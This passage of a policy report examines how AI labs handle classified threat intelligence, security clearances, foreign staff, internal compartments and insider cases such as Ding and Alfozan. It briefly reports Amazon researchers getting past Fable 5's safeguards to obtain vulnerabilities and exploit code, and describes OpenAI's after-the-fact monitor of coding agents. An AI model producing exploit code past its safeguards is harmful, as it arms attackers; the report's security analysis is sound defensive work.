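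| Checks | Questionnaire, criminal and credit records, and the records of the Security Service (MI5) | The same, plus a full review of finances and interviews with the applicant and referees |
| Interview with the applicant | Only if there are concerns | Always |
| Formal review | Within 10 years, or 7 for contractors whose company has no facility clearance | Within 7 years |

An intermediate level, the Enhanced Security Check, adds a detailed interview and a financial review to SC. It covers jobs that require access to Secret codeword material, so a lab employee who needed intelligence classified only as Secret might still need more than an ordinary SC.

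In Britain, as in the United States, people cannot apply for vetting on their own initiative. The government department responsible for a post decides whether the holder needs it. Needing classified material from another country can justify either SC or DV, so Britain could in principle vet a lab employee to share a US report.

Britain is more open to foreign nationals than the United States. Its official guidance has no general citizenship rule for SC or DV. *Understanding SC clearance criteria and what applicants need to know*, a guide from the recruitment site Security Cleared Jobs, says that SC applicants do not usually need British citizenship but must normally have lived in Britain for the previous five years. It adds that officials may favour applicants from certain Commonwealth and NATO countries. Employers commonly quote a ten-year residence requirement for DV. Departments can reserve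 particular posts for British nationals, and documents marked UK EYES ONLY are closed to other nationalities.

Under the residence rule, a British AI researcher who has spent the past six years in San Francisco may not qualify for SC, because British officials have too little recent history to check. The researcher may therefore lack the clearance needed for a US document marked for Britain, despite having the right nationality. An Indian researcher who has spent those six years in London may qualify for SC but has the wrong nationality for the document.

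British vetting therefore gives foreign staff more access to British secrets than to American ones. If British intelligence discovered an attack on a lab, British officials could decide to brief a cleared Indian engineer in London, but they would first need American consent if the warning came from the NSA.

### Google DeepMind and other labs with offices abroad

Google DeepMind's researchers in London and their colleagues in California may work on the same model, but two governments would have to clear them. The London office would also need British approval to hold classified documents. Before a US company can share classified work with a company in Britain, DCSA must ask the British authorities to confirm that company's clearance, which must be reconfirmed every year. An export authorisation must also be in place before the companies negotiate or award a contract.

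The offices would not be free to exchange classified documents just because they belong to the same corporate group. DCSA's *International Transfers* requires classified material to cross borders through channels that both governments have approved, with an official from each government overseeing the handover. With special permission, an employee can sometimes hand-carry a document classified no higher than Secret. The company must generally give DCSA at least five working days' notice.

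Conversation is restricted too, because telling someone about classified intelligence counts as disclosure. Suppose a cleared American at Google reads in a classified report that attackers have broken into software used by both her office and the London office. She could not explain the report to a London colleague on an ordinary video call, even if that colleague had a British clearance. She could pass on an instruction to replace the software if officials had cleared that instruction for unclassified use.

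During an attack, it would probably be quicker for each government to brief the office in its own country. The NSA would send the report to its British counterpart, GCHQ, and British officials would brief the cleared staff in London. The NSA would have to agree to this, because a government that receives US intelligence may not pass it to a company without permission. The two agencies could settle in advance which warnings to share with the company and who in London would receive them.

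Britain can impose similar limits on information it shares with the United States. A US contractor that receives classified British information needs Britain's written consent before showing it to nationals of a third country. A warning from GCHQ might therefore reach Google's cleared Americans in California but not their French colleagues.

### Could the two countries recognise each other's clearances?

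Under mutual recognition, each country would accept the other's vetting instead of repeating it. The United States Studies Centre, a research centre at the University of Sydney, recommends a "reciprocal vetting process" for Britain and the United States. Its evidence comes from AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. Many defence companies operate in all three countries, but their offices often cannot discuss sensitive work with each other because the governments classify the same information differently. Slow clearances have also kept important staff out of joint projects.

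The centre's proposal covers defence cooperation in general and has no detailed scheme for AI labs, but a lab with offices in London and San Francisco would face a similar problem. The proposal's point about classification also shows why recognising clearances would not be enough. If Britain classified a test result as Secret and the United States classified it as Top Secret, an SC holder could read the British version but not the American one.

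There is some precedent for the United States dropping a check for a close ally. The centre notes that in 2019 the British government reported that British-owned companies working under special security agreements no longer needed a lengthy US national-interest review before handling certain highly sensitive information. This concession helps companies rather than individuals.

US officials might find it easier to recognize British DV clearances than SC ones, because even an LAA requires a Top Secret-level investigation and SC does not normally include an interview. They would also have to decide whether to accept British clearances held by people who are not British. They could start with British citizens who have DV, though this would help few lab employees.

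A more practical first step might be to divide up the investigation. If a British researcher had spent four of the past ten years in Manchester and six in California, British officials could check the Manchester years and US officials the California years, each using records they already understand. The United States could then make its own decision without accepting every part of the British system.

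UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes an agreement between the two countries' AI institutes to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange experts. Classified information is easier to share with a British specialist on such an exchange than with a lab employee, because the specialist would be working for a government. The announcement contains no commitment by either country to recognise the other's clearances.

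### Is wider release worth the risk?

A Five Eyes marking could add at most two readers from the team of ten. Those two might be essential, for example if the British researcher wrote the software that the attackers are exploiting. If neither would act differently after reading the report, releasing it more widely does not help the lab.

The risk depends on whether the allies already have the information. If a report has gone to all the Five Eyes governments, showing it to one more vetted person adds a small risk. Changing a report's marking from NOFORN to releasable to the Five Eyes makes it available to four more governments, and potentially to many officials in each. An individual exception for the British researcher could expose it to far fewer people, if the United States is willing to release that information to Britain.

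The agency that produced the report has good reason to be cautious, because a leak could lose it a source that took years to develop, while most of the benefit of sharing the report goes to the lab. An officer who refuses a request may never learn that the lab failed to stop an attack as a result. ODNI tries to counter this caution by telling agencies to minimize restrictive markings and to write reports they can release. A cleared American at the lab can also challenge a NOFORN marking they believe an agency applied by mistake.

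Agencies could use these rules better by asking labs early which employees would have to respond to an attack. If one of them is British, the agency can write the main report for release to Britain from the start and put source details in a NOFORN annex. It can use DISPLAY ONLY if British officials need to see the information but not keep it. Neither choice would get the employee a clearance, so the lab and the two governments would have to arrange the vetting well before they had anything urgent to share.

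## How does a lab work when only some staff are cleared?

A cleared manager may learn that part of a training run is unsafe and be forbidden to tell the engineers why. The manager could ask the agency for an unclassified summary, use a small cleared team as go-betweens, give instructions without reasons, or let government staff check the run and report only the result.

### A compromised supplier

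Suppose the team of ten backs up its training computers with software from a small company. The Canadian researcher, who has no access to classified information, looks after this software. A foreign intelligence service has broken into the supplier and hidden malicious code in an update. The code sends files abroad only while the computers are saving a new copy of the model, so an engineer who tests an idle machine will find nothing. The NSA learned this from a source inside the foreign service, where only a handful of people know how the code works. The team's manager, an American with a Secret clearance, reads the NSA's report at a government office.

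The NSA could issue **an unclassified summary** that names the bad update and lists internet addresses to block, but leaves out the foreign service and the source. It did something similar for encryption in December 2026. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the agency listed upgrades to make and advised isolating and monitoring any system that could not be fixed at once.

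The Canadian researcher could act on such a summary immediately and discuss it with anyone. But the NSA would probably not say when the code runs, because so few people know this. She might test an idle machine, find nothing and decide that the warning was a mistake. The summary might also take days to write and approve, and the computers would keep saving the model in the meantime.

The government could also send out a fix without mentioning spies. Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with other agencies and willing AI companies to find software flaws and distribute patches. If the clearinghouse announced a flaw in the backup software, customers would have an ordinary reason to act. The announcement would be convincing only if normal testing could have found the flaw, and the patch would be hard to trust if it came from a compromised supplier.

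A lab could have a cleared liaison team of two or three employees who read reports for it, question the agency and turn the answers into unclassified advice. At least one of them has to understand the training computers. That person would see that testing an idle machine would be useless and could ask the NSA for permission to recommend a test under normal working conditions, which a policy adviser with a Top Secret clearance might not think to do. The NSA might well agree, since this is standard advice and reveals little.

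According to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the agency asked the two companies to do this research only through tightly defined teams that coordinate closely with it. Those teams would do the research themselves, whereas a liaison team mainly passes on advice. The account does not mention clearances.

A liaison team can become a bottleneck, especially if both members are unavailable. They must also remember which facts they learned from classified reports. If the Canadian researcher asks whether the problem is worse during saves, their silence may reveal the answer. A safer policy would be to refuse all questions about the reasons for a change, even when the answer is harmless.

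**Instructions without reasons.** On Monday afternoon, the quickest option is to tell the team, without saying why, to stop the run, disconnect the computers from the internet and remove the backup software. The manager should agree the wording with the NSA first, because even an instruction can reveal a secret. If the lab drops a supplier an hour after its manager visits a government office, an insider could guess why. The lab could hide which supplier it was targeting by reviewing them all at once, but this would cost far more.

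Without knowing what mattered, the Canadian researcher might switch to another product from the same supplier, restore the computers from a copy that contained the bad update, or wipe a disk that investigators needed. The manager could prevent these mistakes only by anticipating each one. Engineers might accept one unexplained stop but object to the fourth in a year. A second cleared person could at least confirm that each stop had a good reason.

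The lab could give the NSA a copy of an affected computer's disk to test. Government specialists could use everything they knew about the malicious code and tell the lab only whether they had found it. They would have to imitate the lab's systems closely enough for the code to run, and the disk might contain the lab's own secrets. A clean result would cover only the computer tested.

Government testing is better suited to measuring a model's dangerous abilities, as in the NSA's classified cyber benchmark. It may also help the lab comply with export law. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* warns that a weapons or cyber test could release controlled information to the person running it, which is a problem if that law treats them as foreign. However, Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the private sector knows much more about AI safety than the government.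 If so, officials who test a model without the lab's engineers may get a misleading result.

For the backup software, the lab would do best to combine these methods. The manager could stop the run on Monday, and as soon as the NSA approved the wording, the liaison team could explain how to test the computers. A summary for the whole company could follow. The government's test could confirm the findings, but the lab shouldn't wait for it before making repairs.

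### Cleared staff on classified networks

Little is publicly known about the lab employees who work on classified networks. OpenAI gave one of the fuller accounts in February 2026, when it announced its agreement with the Department of War. The agreement provides for cleared engineers, and for safety researchers to help improve the system over time. OpenAI also runs and updates its own filters, which it says let it check independently that nobody crosses its "red lines", such as the one against mass domestic surveillance. Two days after the announcement, it added that the department's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services.

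OpenAI did not say how many employees were cleared, to what level, or what they could tell their colleagues. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), a Pentagon official said the department wanted AI tools at all classification levels, but declined to discuss the timing or the software design.

Anthropic's Claude reached classified networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which ran the software platform and cloud services. A lab that leaves this work to other companies may need fewer cleared engineers, but its researchers will probably see less of how the model behaves in use.

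A lab's cleared researchers may struggle to pass on what they learn. Models for spy agencies typically run on servers disconnected from the public internet, according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. Anthropic also adapts the government version of its model so that it does not reject documents for having classified markings. A lab's main research team may therefore be unable to see a failure in the government model or reproduce it on the public one.

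Cleared staff can sometimes share a problem with uncleared colleagues by inventing an unclassified example. Suppose a model keeps confusing two ships in classified naval reports. A cleared researcher could write a fictional log of fishing boats with the same layout and check whether the model makes the same mistake. If it does, and an official agrees that the log reveals nothing classified, uncleared colleagues can use it to fix the model. If the failure depends on the classified content, the cleared researchers may have to fix it on their own.

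### Need to know inside the lab

A lab can also apply a need-to-know rule to its own secrets without the government's permission. It divides information into compartments, each with a list of people who may see it. Access logs record who opened what, and restricted rooms stop other people from overhearing conversations or seeing screens. In 2025 Anthropic announced "multiple clearance levels" and permissions based on each employee's role, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices*. These are company rules and don't give anyone a government clearance.

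OpenAI restricts access to sensitive projects through a policy it calls "information tenting". While it was developing its o1 model in 2024, only employees admitted to the project could discuss it in shared office space, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. "You either had everything or nothing," a person familiar with the policy told the Financial Times. Under such a rule, someone who needs one test result must join the whole project or go without. OpenAI has since refined the policy. By July 2025, it had also introduced biometric entry checks and kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*.

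Later reports suggest that tenting left large gaps. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that employees could see details of projects unrelated to their work because the company kept most of its code in one repository. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, according to the Reuters story, carried by The Indian Express. In July 2026, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into employees' ChatGPT accounts, and used those accounts to reach the repository.

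OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights or other critical details of its models. Both accounts could be true, because a company can guard its most important projects well and still leave a lot of useful information where any employee, or anyone who steals an employee's login, can find it.

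*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), explains why algorithmic insights are hard to protect. These are techniques or know-how that make AI models better or cheaper to build. Such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. An engineer can explain a valuable insight in conversation, whereas model weights are large files that a lab can secure on a few servers.

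The RAND report describes five levels of protection and uses the same example request to illustrate each. Dr Chen, a fictional researcher who chooses training data, asks how that choice affects another team's secret method for training models cheaply.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | How Dr Chen gets her answer | What an intruder in her team's systems could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | She reads the full method in the other team's files | The full method, and other teams' secrets |
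| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary | The summary and her own team's work |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | An authorised colleague writes a summary without the method and sends it through a monitored channel | The same, but unusual requests for more would raise an alarm |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Two people approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark identifying her copy | The same, but a leaked copy could be traced |
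| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Two people carry the summary between isolated buildings after a security officer has checked it | The same, with no network link to the other team |

From level 2 upwards, Dr Chen gets a summary of what she needs and never sees the method. She is in a similar position to an engineer who receives an unclassified version of an NSA report. She can make better decisions about data, but she cannot check whether her colleague left out something important.

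The five levels are based largely on the judgement of experts whom the RAND team consulted in workshops and interviews, so they are not proof that any set of rules would stop a particular attacker. The experts broadly agreed on the first two levels but disagreed about the measures that would most harm productivity and company culture. Most on both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive.

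At level 5, a lab would need something close to a government clearance system for its own research. Only people cleared by one country, or vetted in an equivalent way, could see the most sensitive insights. These staff could not work on the insights from home, would face travel restrictions, and might have to live on site. This seems excessive for most of a lab's work. Level 3 is a more realistic aim for important projects, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect staff to notice the inconvenience even at that level.

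### AI assistants that can read everything

Compartments only work if people can't learn what is in files they aren't allowed to open. An AI assistant with wider access can reveal that information when it answers their questions. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the AI company Unstructured, gave the example of an analyst who covers Iraq asking an assistant for the real names of US agents in Asia. He said compartmentalization would be lost if the assistant had learned all of an agency's secrets.

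One remedy is to keep secrets out of the model's training data and give each user a separate library:

1. The user asks a question.
2. The system searches only the documents that this user may see.
3. It gives the relevant passages to the model, which writes an answer.
4. It deletes the question, passages and answer when the session ends.

The Iraq analyst's library would contain nothing about agents in Asia, so the assistant could not reveal their names. But a smaller library makes the assistant less useful. A lab's assistant might, for example, fail to find the cause of a training fault because half the evidence was in another team's files.

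Labs have a harder problem with coding agents, AI systems that can search files, run commands and change software with little supervision. The size and complexity of OpenAI's repository may once have deterred intruders, but an agent can now sort through it for them. Insiders can misuse these tools too. According to a court filing, an engineer charged with hiding a recorder at OpenAI had used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

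*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes controls on what the company's coding agents can access, when a person must approve their actions, and what records they leave. OpenAI also has an AI monitor that looks for suspicious behaviour and refers cases to human reviewers. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reported in March that the monitor reviewed sessions after they had ended. That can help catch someone who has misused an agent, but by then the person has already read the answer, so limits on access are more important than monitoring. The RAND report's level 4 recommendations would also ban coding assistants that run outside the lab's own systems, a rule that should be easier for an AI developer to follow than for most companies.

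Classified documents should never be on a lab's ordinary network, so its assistant should have no way to read them. But it could still piece together clues about them from unclassified records. In the case of the backup software, the manager's calendar might show a visit to a government office, the purchasing records might show a cancelled contract, and the engineers' task list might show an urgent repair. An assistant that could search all three might work out why the run had stopped. The lab should restrict access to these records before the manager gives the first instruction.

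### The cost in speed and shared knowledge

Labs do not appear to have published measurements of how much compartments slow their research. Most of the evidence comes from unnamed staff. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote after resigning in 2026 that competition was so intense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

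Small delays in sharing information can add up. Suppose an engineer needs five answers from another team to find a fault, and each answer determines the next question. If each reply takes ten minutes, she could have all five within an hour. If someone must spend two working days writing and approving a summary for each answer, she will wait two weeks. A lab can reduce the delay by putting people who often need each other's work in the same compartment, although a thief who got into it would then learn more.

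Teams may also repeat each other's failed experiments if they can't warn each other about them. This is particularly wasteful in AI research, where an experiment can use a great deal of computing time. Labs could keep a list of failed ideas that more people can read, with the most sensitive details removed.

Safety work can suffer as well. If a classified warning leads a lab to replace some of its training data, a researcher who later studies the model's odd behaviour may not know that the original data was suspect. She could spend weeks looking for a fault in the training method. Someone on the liaison team should therefore review investigations like hers and ask the agency what the team can tell her.

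The reasons for a decision can also be lost when staff leave. A year after the team removes the backup software, a new engineer might notice that the old product was cheaper and install it again. If the NSA agrees, the manager should add a note to the lab's records that engineers must ask the security team before reversing the change. The manager should also ask the NSA every few months whether the rest of the team can be told what happened.

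## What is lost when foreign staff are shut out?

When a rule shuts out foreign staff, a lab loses whatever only they know. Outsiders can't reliably measure this loss, partly because published figures on AI researchers don't record citizenship. The best evidence of what happens in practice comes from June 2026, when the Commerce Department cut foreign persons off from two Anthropic models for 18 days.

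### How much of the workforce is foreign?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that about 70 percent of the country's leading AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That figure is not specific to the staff of any lab.

The research group MacroPolo made a second count, based on where researchers took their first degree. Just Security reports that 38 percent of people who published at NeurIPS and other leading AI conferences had been undergraduates in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. The article dates the latest sample to 2024, but the sample may come from the 2022 conference, so the figures are a rough guide.

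Neither measure shows who is a US citizen today. A researcher who studied in Beijing and became a US citizen in 2021 counts as Chinese-educated, but she can apply for a clearance. A Chinese citizen who took his first degree in Toronto is left out of the Chinese total, even though he faces the tightest legal limits of anyone on the team.

To work out what it would lose under an access rule, a lab needs to know how many of its staff are citizens, permanent residents or neither. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, of whom 600 are citizens, 150 are permanent residents and 250 are neither. A rule that reserves access for citizens would exclude 400 researchers, while an export order would exclude at most 250.

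### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for cyber defence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

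At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story published by iTnews, reports that he warned of an unacceptable risk that the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern.

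NDTV, citing the New York Times, reported that the company had less than 90 minutes to act. It could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. But David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

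The government then reversed the order in two steps:

| Date | What the government did | What Anthropic's foreign-person staff could use without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Required a licence for both models | Neither model |
| 26 June | Exempted more than 100 US institutions and Anthropic's own foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only | Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Dropped the licence requirement | Both models |

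Under the second letter, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could for four days lawfully use the version with fewer safeguards but not the one the company had made safe for the public. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about misuse and more joint research. None of its listed commitments concerned vetting foreign staff, so the settlement does not protect them if officials object to another model.

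Officials have kept open the option of barring foreign employees from frontier models. Some floated the idea before the June executive order on AI, but industry pushback kept it out of the order, according to reporting by The Information cited in Just Security. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models, S&P Global (2026) reported.

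A future order could affect foreign staff more severely. During the dispute, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. A company that can sort its users by nationality could keep serving Americans and exclude only foreigners. That would spare many customers but remove much of the commercial pressure to settle quickly.

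### "Foreign national" or "foreign person"?

Accounts of the June letter disagree about whom it covered. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence to release the models "to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times based on a copy of the letter. "Foreign person" is an export-control term that excludes permanent residents. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces it to a definition in the export regulations.

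The broader wording comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which describes an order covering "any foreign national", including "foreign national Anthropic employees". This was the company's paraphrase, but RUSI and others later quoted it as the letter's own text. Lutnick added to the confusion on 26 June by using "foreign national employees" in his second letter.

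The original order therefore covered Anthropic's staff on work visas and its foreign staff overseas, but not staff who were permanent residents of the United States. After rumours that the order had locked out Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher at the company, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* reported that he has a green card and was exempt. The exemption did not help customers who were permanent residents, because Anthropic had switched the models off for everyone.

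The order would have treated the Canadian and the Chinese researcher in the team of ten alike, which is unusual for export law.

### Does using a model count as an export?

Deemed export rules use a foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer born in India who later became a Canadian citizen would normally count as Canadian.

The deemed-export rule probably applies to an engineer who works directly with a model's weights, because that engineer has access to the technology itself. It applies less clearly to a colleague who only queries the model and never sees the weights or the code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that BIS issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 treating remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. Congress is considering a bill to give BIS power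 over remote access, which suggests that BIS may not already have it.

The department could argue that access to a model is close to possession of it, because a foreign company can copy much of the model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training a rival on the answers. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing the model to ordinary software. People can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, but the deemed-export rule still does not cover the finished program.

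The courts may not settle this soon. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, but the government withdrew the order a week later. Until a court or Congress decides, a lab that receives a similar letter will probably obey first, because guessing wrong carries criminal penalties.

### Licences for one person at a time

A lab can ask the government to let a foreign employee use controlled technology. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials use to judge the risk that the technology will end up somewhere it shouldn't. The employee must stay away from the controlled work while officials decide. Officials can make approval conditional on the lab following a technology control plan.

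Applying for a licence for each person is manageable for a handful of specialists. But if an order like the one in June covered all 250 foreign persons in the hypothetical lab of 1,000, the lab would have to file 250 applications. The State, Defense and Energy departments also review licence applications. Kessler told the House committee that the June letter needed no such review, so the government can exclude a whole workforce much more easily than it can readmit one engineer.

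Outside an emergency order, the rules for sharing controlled technology with foreign staff depend heavily on nationality. Existing exceptions let companies release some of this technology to citizens of partner countries without a licence. No comparable exception covers Chinese citizens, so a lab would have to apply for a licence for a Chinese researcher in cases where a British colleague might not need one.

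Arms-export rules are stricter still. They cover technical data about weapons and other military items, and the government has a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals. An AI model can produce information that nobody has written down before, so a researcher testing whether it can help design a weapon may not know whether an answer falls under the civilian rules or the arms rules until it appears.

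Just Security's solution is to keep Chinese nationals off tests designed to draw out weapons information, such as certain chemical, biological and nuclear evaluations, and let them use the model for other work. In the team of ten, the Chinese researcher could still maintain the monitoring tools but would not run those tests. The loss would be small if someone else could run them, but larger if he had designed them, because he could no longer check whether his method worked.

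### Do foreign researchers leave?

Early accounts describe confusion and worry rather than resignations. Anthropic's managers gave several different explanations for the order, according to NDTV, and one employee asked colleagues, "Does anyone know what to believe?" OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff the company had argued forcefully to the government that leading in AI depends on hiring from anywhere in the world, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), which cites The Information.

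Eighteen days is too short to show much about hiring. Most people do not change jobs or countries in under three weeks, and the government exempted Anthropic's staff from part of the order after two weeks. A better test would compare how often foreign candidates accepted offers before and after June, and check whether those who refused gave the order as a reason. The labs have this information, but they have commercial reasons to keep it private.

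*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) predicts that lasting controls would make it very difficult for US labs to attract foreign talent. This is plausible, because a researcher who might lose access to her own project overnight has a reason to prefer an employer elsewhere. China is the main alternative, according to Just Security, and it recruits researchers through programmes such as Qiming, including researchers with no previous ties to the country. But pay, computing power and colleagues also matter, and a researcher may accept some legal risk to work on the best models.

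Earlier scrutiny of Chinese-born scientists gives some idea of the longer-term effects. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to cases against university researchers over undisclosed Chinese ties. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie and colleagues, surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese origin working at US universities and found widespread fear, which led many to consider leaving the country or to stop applying for federal grants. It also found a steady rise in the number moving back to China, based on the affiliations listed on scientific papers.

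Considering a move is much easier than making one, and better opportunities in China probably explain part of the increase. AI labs also differ from universities, since they pay more and do not depend on federal grants. But the survey suggests that scrutiny affects far more people than it formally targets. A rule aimed at a few sensitive projects could still discourage a Chinese-born American who is entitled to work on them.

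### Would a small group of citizens be enough?

An official could reply that a lab does not need every foreign researcher near its most sensitive work, because a few dozen cleared citizens could handle it. This is mostly right for government secrets. The lab knows in advance that it will need people to read threat reports, maintain models on classified networks and discuss nuclear tests with officials, and it can recruit citizens for those jobs.

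The case is weaker for building and repairing the model itself, because the knowledge needed is spread across many people. Suppose a model has 20 main components, two people understand each one, and half the researchers are foreign. If nationality doesn't affect who works on what, both experts will be foreign for about a quarter of the components, leaving about five that no citizen understands well. With three experts per component, the number would fall to two or three.

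The lab could close the gap by training a citizen on every component, but this takes time and keeps researchers from their other work while they teach. The lab also has to repeat the training whenever someone leaves.

Shutting out foreign staff causes the most difficulty when a model needs urgent repairs. Rozenshtein warns that a control on model weights could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. In the month before Fable 5's release, Anthropic moved staff from several teams to double the number of people working on its cyber safeguards. If many of the people doing this work were foreign persons, the order would have removed their access to the model just when the government wanted better safeguards.

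Anthropic trained the improved filter while the restrictions were in force, which gives the official's argument some support. But the filter is a separate, smaller AI system, so foreign staff may have been able to work on it without using Fable 5. The company also had help from Amazon and the government, and the task was narrow. A fault deep in the main model could have been much harder to fix without foreign staff.

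A small cleared group also cannot replace the people who make unplanned discoveries, such as the encryption weaknesses of December 2026. Choosing the group in advance does not help much when the lab cannot predict who will make the discovery.

A lab could test now how well it would cope without its foreign staff, rather than wait for another letter. It could plant a fault in a small training run, let only staff who are citizens work on the repair for two days, and record each question they needed to ask a foreign colleague. The questions would show which jobs need a second expert.

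## How large is the insider risk, and what does vetting catch?

Nobody knows how many people at AI labs are passing secrets to outsiders. The clearest public cases are one at Google that ended in a conviction and one at OpenAI that is still being prosecuted, but court records omit thefts that nobody noticed. Both defendants were foreign nationals. Neither was charged over government secrets, so the clearance rules would probably not have prevented either case.

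### Linwei Ding and Google's files

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the indictment, as reported in Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*, he began taking files in 2022. He copied their contents into Apple Notes on his work laptop and uploaded more than 500 files. Around that time, a Beijing startup offered him an executive job at about $14,800 a month.

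A grand jury indicted Ding in 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft of Artificial Intelligence-Related Trade*. The Indian Express reports that a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages about Google's AI technology on behalf of China. Much of the material described the data centres where Google trains its models.

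The files Ding copied belonged to Google, so no clearance rule applied to them. The deemed-export rule would have covered him only if he had no green card and the files contained controlled technology. A background check in 2019 would probably have found nothing, because he didn't start copying files until three years later. Google would have had a better chance of catching him by repeating the checks, asking staff about outside jobs, and looking for unusual copying.

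Besides Ding, the Justice Department has charged three Silicon Valley engineers in a case over the alleged taking of Google's secrets. It alleges that two of them sent hundreds of Google files to channels on an outside messaging platform. The case does not appear to involve a frontier model.

### The recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan is a Saudi citizen who studied at MIT and worked at Meta for five years. He became a US permanent resident in 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026). OpenAI hired him as an engineer in July 2025.

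On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that Alfozan put it there. He had no permission to enter the room, which executives used to discuss unpublished research, product plans and the company's dealings with the government.

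OpenAI then installed a camera, which filmed him checking behind the television on 5 October. Later that day, security staff found a second recorder in a bag he had left in another room, according to The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

Alfozan is charged with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The indictment does not accuse him of espionage or trade-secret theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, although his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

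Prosecutors first told the court that they knew of no evidence that the former OpenAI engineer had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. But their 23 November filing described hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations, many of which covered "what may be trade secrets", according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. They also said in the filing that he had been in frequent contact with people linked to the Saudi government. His lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to that government.

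The next day, Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said (Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*). Prosecutors asked the court on 25 November to return him to custody, citing his ties to Saudi Arabia (KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, cited the case as a warning to AI companies but did not call it state-sponsored, Asianet Newsable reported.

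In October, before prosecutors described the recordings, OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. Recordings alone could still do a lot of damage. "You don't have to steal an entire AI model to get information," Amy Kremer of the advocacy group Humans First told Fox News, according to Mint. A foreign company could learn from one meeting which research had failed and which partner OpenAI was courting.

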